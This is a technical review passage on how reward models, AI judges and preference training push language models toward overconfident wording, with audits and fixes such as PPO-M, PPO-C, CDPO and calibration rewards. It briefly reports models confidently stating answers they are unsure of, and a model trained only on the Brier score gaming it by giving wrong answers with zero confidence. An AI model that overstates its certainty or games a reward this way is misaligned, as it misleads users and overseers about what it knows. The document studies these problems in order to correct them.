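The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for full removal. The average hidden states of hedged and plain answers differ only along $\mathbf{p}$, so the correction multiplies their difference by $1 - \alpha$. If the final layer is linear, as it is in many reward models, the correction also multiplies the average penalty for hedging by this factor. A strength of 0.5 halves the penalty, 1 removes it, and 1.5 turns it into a bonus half as large as the original penalty. This holds exactly for the examples used to find the direction and only approximately for others.

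At full strength, the correction nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy on new questions, as the table above shows. It also made the effect of a hedge depend more on whether the reward model could answer the question. The corrected Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer to an MMLU question above the hedged version 65.4% of the time when it could pick out that answer, but only 33.7% of the time when it couldn't. Before the correction, both figures were close to 100%.

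The corrected models still fall short of the ideal order. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain one 47.1% of the time, up from 2.4% but no better than chance. Removing an average penalty makes a reward model roughly neutral toward hedges, but it doesn't add a reward for hedging a wrong answer.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which measures general performance, was 70.1% both before and after the correction. The direction captures more than the one prefix used to define it. When the original and corrected models disagreed about which answer on that benchmark was better, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' choices as expressing more uncertainty.

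A separate test, adapted from one by Leng and colleagues, shows how the correction can go too far. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer and noted which label the reward model scored highest. They then measured how that label correlated with whether the model could identify the right answer. For this test they removed directions for the three labels instead of the hedging direction.

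| Reward model | No correction | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 1 | $\alpha$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. Fein and colleagues suggest that the label directions can also hold information about correctness, which the correction removes. A correction strength of 0.5 harmed none of the five models, while 1.5 removed nearly all the correlation in the four stronger ones. A developer should therefore choose the strength separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

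Nobody has yet shown that this correction makes a trained language model less overconfident. Fein and colleagues measured the reward models' scores but did not train a language model on the corrected scores.

### AI judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges to label preference pairs or score answers during training. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each answer came in three versions: plain, with a certainty phrase, and with a hedge. The judges also received a reference answer, so the task didn't require factual knowledge.

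The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge accepted as correct, for answers originally written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, certainty phrase | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, certainty phrase | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
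| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer hedged answers than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, slightly favored hedged answers. Certainty phrases mostly lowered acceptance too, so these judges would also push a model towards plain statements.

Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 19 percentage points for right answers and by only 6.5 for wrong ones. A check limited to wrong answers would have made hedging seem to improve GPT-4o's judgment, because it accepted fewer of them. If GPT-4o's verdict were the reward, a model would gain by dropping its hedges however unsure it was.

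Human judges did not show this bias. Nine people, three for each wording, judged 100 of the answers with the reference in view. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and on those with certainty phrases, and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is too small to exclude a bias of a few points, but the result suggests that wording affects raters less when they can check an answer against a reference and only have to decide whether it is correct than when they have a harder task, as the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues did.

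When the judges had to choose between two answers, hedging could reverse the result. With Llama-3-70B as judge, a stronger GPT model won 58.6% of comparisons against a weaker one. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Yet Llama-3-70B had barely penalized hedges when it judged single answers against a reference. A judge therefore needs testing in the format that training will use.

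These judges are now old, and larger models were generally less sensitive to wording. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest judges tested, still had a large bias when judging single answers. Changing the judge's prompt helped in some cases but didn't solve the problem.

### Grading rules that discourage hedging

Written instructions for an AI judge can add to the bias. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, it used the model itself to judge creative writing and other answers that a program cannot check. The model compared answers in pairs under written rules that favor a single, clear answer when the user asks for a choice. The rules also forbid answers from opening with praise for the user or the question, or from explaining why they are good.

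Neither prohibition, as published, mentions doubt. Moonshot nevertheless describes its rules as prohibiting disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and warns that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. It does not report how large the effect is. Moonshot also kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, which may help the judge recognize correct work but would not stop it from applying a rule against hedging.

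A developer can test for this by running the same judge on the same answers with and without each rule. If removing a rule against filler shrinks the penalty for hedging, the judge was treating hedges as filler.

### A wording audit

An audit should report right and wrong answers separately, because hedging should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Let $a$ be the average amount by which a plain right answer outscores its hedged version, and $d$ the average amount by which a hedged wrong answer outscores its plain version. These correspond to the bonus and penalty in the expected-reward check, so if both are positive, plain wording has the higher expected score when the answer's chance of being right is above $d/(a+d)$.

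Here are invented scores for three reward models:

| | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, plain | $a$ | $d$ | Plain wording pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | always |
| Model B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | above 33% |
| Model C | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | above 75% |

Model A has the bias that Fein and colleagues found. It scores any hedged answer one point lower, which is equivalent to a confidence bonus of 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and no normalization, this bonus would multiply the odds of plain wording by about 22,000.

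Models B and C both satisfy the ideal order, but B still rewards a plain statement that has only a 40% chance of being right. A developer therefore has to check the threshold as well as the order.

Averaging over right and wrong answers would hide these differences, because the result would depend on the mix of answers as much as on the reward model. For Model C, the average is a penalty of 0.1 for hedging if 80% of the test answers are right and a bonus of 0.5 if half are right.

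The audit itself has eight steps:

1. Collect about 400 questions with known answers from the subjects that training will cover. Write one right and one plausible wrong answer to each. With 400 questions, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points.
2. Write each answer in a plain version, a version with a certainty word and a version with a hedge. Use several phrases of each kind, in roughly the proportions that the language model uses them, and have a person check that the content hasn't changed.
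3. Add a version with a neutral phrase about as long as the hedge, such as "The answer to the question you asked is". A hedge makes an answer longer, and reward models can also react to length.
4. Score every version in the format that training will use. Calculate $a$, $d$ and the threshold, and repeat the calculation with certainty words in place of plain wording.
5. Count how often a hedged right answer scores below a plain wrong one. Each such case is a pair in which wording outweighs truth.
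6. Split the results by whether the reward model ranks the two plain answers correctly. A reward model that cannot tell right from wrong on a question has no basis for rewarding a hedge there, and a correction for wording won't give it one.
7. Run the test on human raters too, if they supply the preferences. Show each rater only one version of an answer, and give half of them a reference answer. If the penalty for hedging disappears in that half, reference answers may be a cheaper remedy than retraining the reward model.
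8. Check the preference data for hedges in chosen and rejected answers, again separating right answers from wrong ones where possible. A word list is a reasonable start but misses doubt expressed in other ways. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, trained a scorer on texts that people had rated for assertiveness, and it cut the squared error of earlier methods by more than half.

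If the audit finds a penalty for hedging wrong answers, the developer can relabel the data, correct the reward model or change the judge's rules. The developer can then repeat the audit with phrases that were not used in the correction, because a reward model may lose its bias against "I'm not entirely sure" and still penalize "probably".

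## Measuring and correcting confidence inflation in preference training

An audit of a reward model predicts how training will change a language model's confidence. To test that prediction, a developer has to measure the language model's confidence before and after training. Leng and colleagues did this for stated confidence, traced the change to a bias in reward models, and trained new models with two corrected rewards.

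### Comparing a model before and after

The two versions of the model should differ only in preference training, so the earlier one is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The pretrained base model is a poorer starting point because fine-tuning and rewards for correctness can also change its confidence. The developer gives both versions the same questions and the same request to state their confidence, then compares their accuracy, mean stated confidence, ECE and AUROC.

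Papers often report accuracy and ECE but leave out mean stated confidence. A reader can recover it if the model is overconfident in every group of answers, because then

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

If no confidence bin is underconfident, accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE) equals the mean stated confidence. Otherwise, the sum is only an upper limit. ECE can fall while stated confidence rises, if accuracy rises more.

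The prompt format also affects measured calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after all their post-training. When they asked for confidence as a percentage using the same plain prompt, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.55 for the trained ones. Adding the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's, raised the trained models' ECE to 0.61. If only the trained models were given a chat template, the whole increase from 0.39 to 0.61 would appear to come from training. These errors are larger than usual because the researchers asked about all four options of each question, three of which are wrong.

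They also found that models' stated confidence in an answer averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn than when it appeared in the user's. For reasoning models, the developer should also measure confidence at the same stage each time. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that confidence was most useful during the reasoning in models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but after the reasoning in models trained with reinforcement learning.

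### How reward models score a stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested reward models on nearly 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers then ended each answer with a random score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, so the score was unrelated to the answer's quality.

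The first of four conditions used the original pairs without confidence scores. The second gave the rejected answer a high score and the chosen answer a low one. The third paired a chosen answer with itself, giving one copy a high score and the other a low one, and the fourth did the same with rejected answers.

The table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with DPO. A DPO model can also score an answer by how much DPO raised the answer's probability.

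| Comparison | Preference counted | ArmoRM | ArmoRM, no confidence prompt | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Rejected answer | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Rejected with high score, chosen with low | Rejected answer | 59% | 11% | 36% |
| Chosen answer, high or low score | High score | 97% | 61% | 60% |
| Rejected answer, high or low score | High score | 87% | 53% | 59% |

With the confidence prompt, a random number was enough for ArmoRM to give the rejected answer a higher reward than the chosen one in most pairs. Under this prompt, all 15 models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, whether the answers were chosen or rejected.

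The bias was usually much weaker without the prompt, and a StableLM chat model even preferred low scores. The prompt probably leads a reward model to treat the number as part of the requested answer instead of a stray line at the end. The bias still matters, because a language model mostly states a number when someone asks for one. A developer who tests a reward model without the prompt could miss most of the bias.

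As in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the prompt rules out a plain statement and leaves only a choice between sounding sure and sounding unsure.

### What ordinary PPO did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues first compared public models before and after preference training, using one pair for PPO and one for DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models gave a range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly scores at the top of the scale afterward. The same pattern appeared on five other datasets.

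They then ran PPO themselves on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. One run used ordinary prompts and an unmodified reward model. Another used the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so some of the answers being rewarded included one. The table, which calls this second run "PPO with scores", covers Llama3-8B answering directly, without reasoning first. Its confidence column is accuracy plus ECE. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

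| Dataset and model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% | 0.589 |
| CommonsenseQA, ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% | 0.582 |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO with scores | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.511 |
| TruthfulQA, before PPO | 41.1% | 0.461 | 87.3% | 0.551 |
| TruthfulQA, ordinary PPO | 46.5% | 0.425 | 89.0% | 0.544 |
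| TruthfulQA, PPO with scores | 44.1% | 0.548 | 98.8% | 0.525 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their own results are mixed. Across 24 comparisons (two models, six datasets and two ways of answering), expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 and fell in 13.

The result was mixed because accuracy rose along with confidence. Ordinary PPO raised the implied mean confidence in all 24 comparisons, but only by about 1 percentage point on average. Accuracy rose by about 2.7 points on average, often enough to outweigh the rise in confidence and lower ECE. Nobody asked the model for a confidence score during that run, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had little chance to affect training.

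The run with scores is clearer evidence. When Llama3-8B answered directly, its implied confidence rose to nearly 100% on every dataset. On school mathematics (GSM8K) and a counting task, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, the value a model gets by giving every answer the same score. ECE rose on CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA even though accuracy improved on both.

Mistral-7B changed less than Llama3-8B. Leng and colleagues trained it with a KL coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for Llama3-8B, and a stronger KL penalty limits how far any bias in the reward can shift the model. The two models also had different reward models and learning rates, so the KL penalty may not be the whole explanation.

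### The repeated prompt as a confound

The run with scores also differed from ordinary PPO in that it put the same instruction before many prompts, which made the training data less varied. Leng and colleagues offer this as the reason it scored lower than ordinary PPO on MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn conversations scored out of 10 (for Llama3-8B, 7.81 against 8.00).

In runs with a corrected reward model, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 7.88 and then 7.74 as the share of single-turn prompts preceded by the instruction rose from 25% to 50% and then 100%. Calibration had no consistent trend; ECE on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.121 to 0.134, then fell to 0.074. Repeating the instruction may therefore harm conversation, but it probably didn't cause the overconfidence.

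The main experiment allows a more direct comparison, because the run with the corrected reward model and the run with scores used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. The corrected run had a lower ECE in all 24 comparisons. It also scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, so repeated prompts can't be the only reason the uncorrected run scored 7.81.

### Retraining the reward model

The corrected reward model is part of a method called PPO-M. Leng and colleagues further trained an existing reward model on pairs that contain the same answer with a high and a low confidence score. They trained it to prefer the high-confidence version if raters had chosen the answer and the low-confidence version if raters had rejected it.

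Let $D$ be the amount by which the high-confidence version outscores the low-confidence version. The loss is $-\log\sigma(D)$ for a chosen answer and $-\log\sigma(-D)$ for a rejected one. Suppose that, as far as the reward model can tell, an answer has a probability $q$ of being one that raters chose. The expected loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(D) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-D).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(D) - q$, so the loss is smallest when

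$$D = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

High confidence earns 2.2 points more than low confidence at $q = 0.9$ and 1.4 points less at $q = 0.2$. It earns more whenever the chance that raters chose the answer is above 50%, regardless of the chance that the answer is right.

This reward also separates high confidence from low more than it distinguishes degrees of confidence. The high scores in the training data are random numbers from 7 to 10, so they don't train the reward model to prefer a 7 on one answer and a 10 on another. Scores from 4 to 6 never appear in the data.

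Retraining removed much of the bias from Llama3-8B's reward model without affecting its ability to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

| Comparison | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers high confidence on chosen answers | 97% | 64% |
| Prefers high confidence on rejected answers | 94% | 38% |
| Prefers the chosen answer when neither has a score | 83% | 82% |

The distinction is still far from sharp, since the retrained model prefers low confidence on more than a third of chosen answers.

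### Adjusting the reward during PPO

The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. When the language model states a confidence, the trainer removes the score from the answer before the reward model sees it. This gives a reward $\hat r$ that the stated confidence can't influence. The trainer then adds an adjustment:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards. If an answer scores 0.2 above average and the model states a confidence of 0.9, the adjustment is 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the answer scores 0.2 below average at the same confidence, the adjustment is −0.16.

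With a running average of 1, the final rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Answer scores 1.2 | Answer scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

The reward is linear in $s$, so by the expected-reward check, the best confidence is 1 if the expected reward is above average and 0 if it is below average. PPO-C therefore sets a threshold too.

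As a side effect, a model that states zero confidence gets the running average however good its answer is (top row), so it gains nothing by improving the answer. At full confidence, an improvement counts double. This may be one reason why a stronger adjustment reduced Llama3-8B's conversational quality. When Leng and colleagues raised the multiplier from 0.5 to 1 and then 2, ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.155 to 0.115 and then 0.046, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.03 to 7.91 and then 7.87.

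The average has to be updated during training. When the researchers fixed it at its starting value, ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225, no better than without the correction. Rewards normally rise during training, so most answers would soon have scored above a fixed average, and training would have rewarded high confidence on nearly all of them.

### What the corrections achieved

The table compares ECE for Llama3-8B answering directly. The professional questions cover accounting, law, medicine, and either psychology or teaching. The paper's list can be read both ways on the last subject.

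Leng and colleagues name a teaching subset, but the MMLU benchmark they drew on has a psychology subset instead.

| Dataset | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with scores | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
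| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Across both models and both ways of answering, PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did in all 24. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary PPO, by about half a point for PPO-M and a third of a point for PPO-C.

The gains are much less consistent on AUROC. PPO-M beat ordinary PPO in only 13 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C beat it in 16, although Leng and colleagues describe AUROC as consistently higher. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, PPO-C gave Llama3-8B its lowest ECE but an AUROC of 0.486, slightly worse than chance.

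Much of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. An analysis of the scores on TruthfulQA supports this. The model trained with ordinary PPO tended to give a score of 10, while the PPO-M model tended to give a 9. Changing every 10 to a 9 would lower the ECE of a model that is overconfident everywhere, but leave its AUROC unchanged.

Large calibration errors also remain after PPO-C training. On GSM8K, the trained Llama3-8B got about 10% of the problems right when answering directly, but its implied mean confidence was still about 91%.

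The corrections had little effect on general ability. Besides MT-Bench, Leng and colleagues used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests.

| Model and test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with scores | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, MT-Bench | 7.34 | 8.00 | 7.81 | 8.05 | 7.87 |
| Llama3-8B, Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 14.6 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 7.65 | 7.84 | 7.83 | 7.95 | 7.92 |
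| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 9.2 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 9.9 | 11.4 |

With only 80 conversations in MT-Bench, differences of 0.1 or less mean little.

Using both corrections together gave an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, worse than using either one alone. Leng and colleagues suspect that the two conflict, because PPO-M trains the reward model on answers with confidence scores and PPO-C then removes those scores.

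### The version for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so Leng and colleagues added the PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss and called the result CDPO. The original part of the loss still favors chosen answers over rejected ones, and the added part favors high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

They started from public models that had already gone through DPO. As a control, they gave the same models more ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without confidence scores. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B:

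| Test | ECE: DPO | ECE: more DPO | ECE: CDPO | AUROC: DPO | AUROC: more DPO | AUROC: CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, direct | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.617 |
| TruthfulQA, direct | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.104 | 0.573 | 0.567 | 0.623 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.189 | 0.525 | 0.595 | 0.718 |
| SciQ, direct | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.581 | 0.522 | 0.724 |

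The control matters because the extra data alone lowered ECE. On CommonsenseQA, it accounts for about half of the total improvement.

CDPO also improved AUROC, which PPO-M and PPO-C did not do reliably. It beat the original DPO model in all 24 comparisons across Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. On SciQ, CDPO had the worst ECE of the three, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better, which is why both measures are necessary.

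This lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy when the model reasoned before answering, from 57.7% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 64.8% to 56.7% on object counting. Leng and colleagues acknowledge some loss of performance and suggest that better settings or a dataset designed for DPO might reduce it.

### Chosen answers are not always correct

All three methods use a substitute for correct answers. PPO-M and CDPO treat an answer as good if raters chose it, while PPO-C treats an answer as good if its reward is above average.

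In a hypothetical set of 100 answer pairs, 75 of the chosen answers and 45 of the rejected ones are correct. Even if a model learned the raters' choices perfectly, giving chosen answers high confidence and rejected ones low confidence, 25% of its high-confidence answers would be wrong and 45% of its low-confidence answers would be right, for an AUROC of 0.66. Raters who dislike hedges make preference a worse substitute for correctness, because they may choose an answer for its confident wording.

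Leng and colleagues knew of this problem in mathematics data, where the chosen and rejected answers often reach the same solution in different ways. Training a reward model to reward low confidence in a correct solution would be misleading, so they kept only pairs with a large difference in quality scores. Four of their 12 data sources had no such scores, and they sampled pairs from those at random.

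PPO-C's average reward is also an unreliable way to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so nothing in that training makes scores comparable between prompts. A correct answer to one prompt can score below a wrong answer to another. And because the average follows the model's recent rewards, many answers will fall below it even if nearly all are correct.

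Developers can avoid these problems when they are able to get labels based on facts. *LoVeC* (2025) describes DPO training for long answers in which GPT-4o checked the facts and labelled the preference pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was severely overconfident before and after supervised fine-tuning, but DPO on the fact-checked pairs improved its calibration. Letting the model label its own answers worked slightly less well.

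### Earlier findings and internal confidence

Researchers first noticed the effect of preference training in models' internal confidence. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models were overconfident after RLHF, and OpenAI reported the same for GPT-4 in 2023. Leng and colleagues cite both reports and say the likely reason is that RLHF sharpens the output distribution.

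In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that in models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence can be better calibrated than internal confidence, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recount. If RLHF makes a model's internal probabilities less useful, a developer might therefore make up for some of the loss by asking the model how confident it is. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that stated confidence is still too high when a model is simply asked for it. The paper also reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

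The advantage of stated confidence did not appear in the six newer models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. With the chat template, the trained models had an average ECE of 0.22 for internal confidence and 0.61 for stated percentages. But the comparison favors internal confidence, because a model's probabilities for the four options have to sum to 1, while its stated percentages for four separate questions need not.

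In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers given with high internal confidence, defined as an average token probability of at least 95%. The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. Without a chat template, the increase was still 4- to 14-fold in the three pairs they tested.

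The tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate, which explains part of their higher ECE but can't explain a tenfold rise in confident errors. The comparison doesn't separate the stages of post-training, but Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama model through them. They report that supervised fine-tuning concentrated the model's probabilities and preference training then widened the favored token's lead.

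DPO can keep strengthening a model's preference for chosen answers over rejected ones because its loss never quite reaches zero. Huang and colleagues limited this effect according to how uncertain the model is. In training runs that went through the data several times, the limit reduced Mistral-7B's highly confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. They did not test stated confidence.

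### Current frontier models

Measurements of frontier models cover only the released versions, so they lack a baseline from before preference training. They can show how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but not how much preference training changed that match.

The results vary widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875.

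Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, so modern training does not inevitably produce overconfidence.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on reading charts and tables from images.

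| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Only Gemini was clearly overconfident, but the quiz had just 34 underlying questions and was easy for the other models. In a harder task with financial documents, the models Sánchez tested were right 67% to 89% of the time, and Sánchez describes their confidence as the same whether they were right or wrong.

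Overconfidence was much greater on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it estimated an average chance of 62%. It settled nine of them (10%) in a campaign of almost three weeks.

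The estimates still helped distinguish the problems the model settled from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The model's choice of problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of problems that look solvable will include many whose difficulty it underestimated. The task also differs from rating a finished answer, since the model had to predict its own success before it began.

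In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A reward for confident wording would widen this gap between stated and actual confidence. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

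## Rewarding stated probabilities for matching outcomes

Leng and colleagues had to use raters' preferences as a substitute for correctness. When a program can check answers against a key, as in mathematics or factual quizzes, the reward can compare the stated probability with whether the answer was correct. With the right formula, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

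### Why squared error favors the true probability

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. If no other probability does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Used as a reward, it takes a minus sign, so a right answer earns $-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

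$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

Only the term $-(c-p)^2$ depends on the stated confidence. It is zero at $c = p$ and negative everywhere else, so the average reward is highest only when the model states the true probability. Overstating or understating confidence by 0.1 lowers the average reward by 0.01, and an error of 0.3 lowers it by 0.09.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The derivative of its expected value is $p/c - (1-p)/(1-c)$, which is zero at $c = p$. The logarithmic score punishes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer stated at 99%, the penalty is 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. Two rules can therefore reward the same probability most and still train a model differently. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) makes this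 point about training that compares answers within a group, as GRPO does.

Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the plain gap, the expected reward would be $-p + c(2p-1)$, which is linear in $c$. The best stated confidence would then be 1 whenever $p$ is above 50% and 0 whenever it is below.

### RLCR: correctness minus squared error

The Brier score alone is a poor reward for a model that also has to find the answer. The model can get the highest possible score, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. If it instead gives an answer with probability $p$ of being correct and states that probability, it loses $p(1-p)$ on average. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

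*Beyond Binary Rewards* solves this by adding a point for correctness. Its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The expected reward is $p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which simplifies to $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. It is still highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so an honest model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

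The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with a modified form of GRPO and no KL penalty. The model reasoned about the question, answered, analyzed its own uncertainty and then stated a probability. One training set was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so some questions were much harder than others. The other training set consisted of mathematics problems.

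| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
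| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR improved both calibration measures in all three tests, with little or no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, it did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained only to predict whether the answers were right and had an ECE of 0.07. On the six other datasets, RLCR's lead over this model in ECE was about the same (0.21 against 0.24), but its lead in AUROC grew from 0.03 to 0.10.

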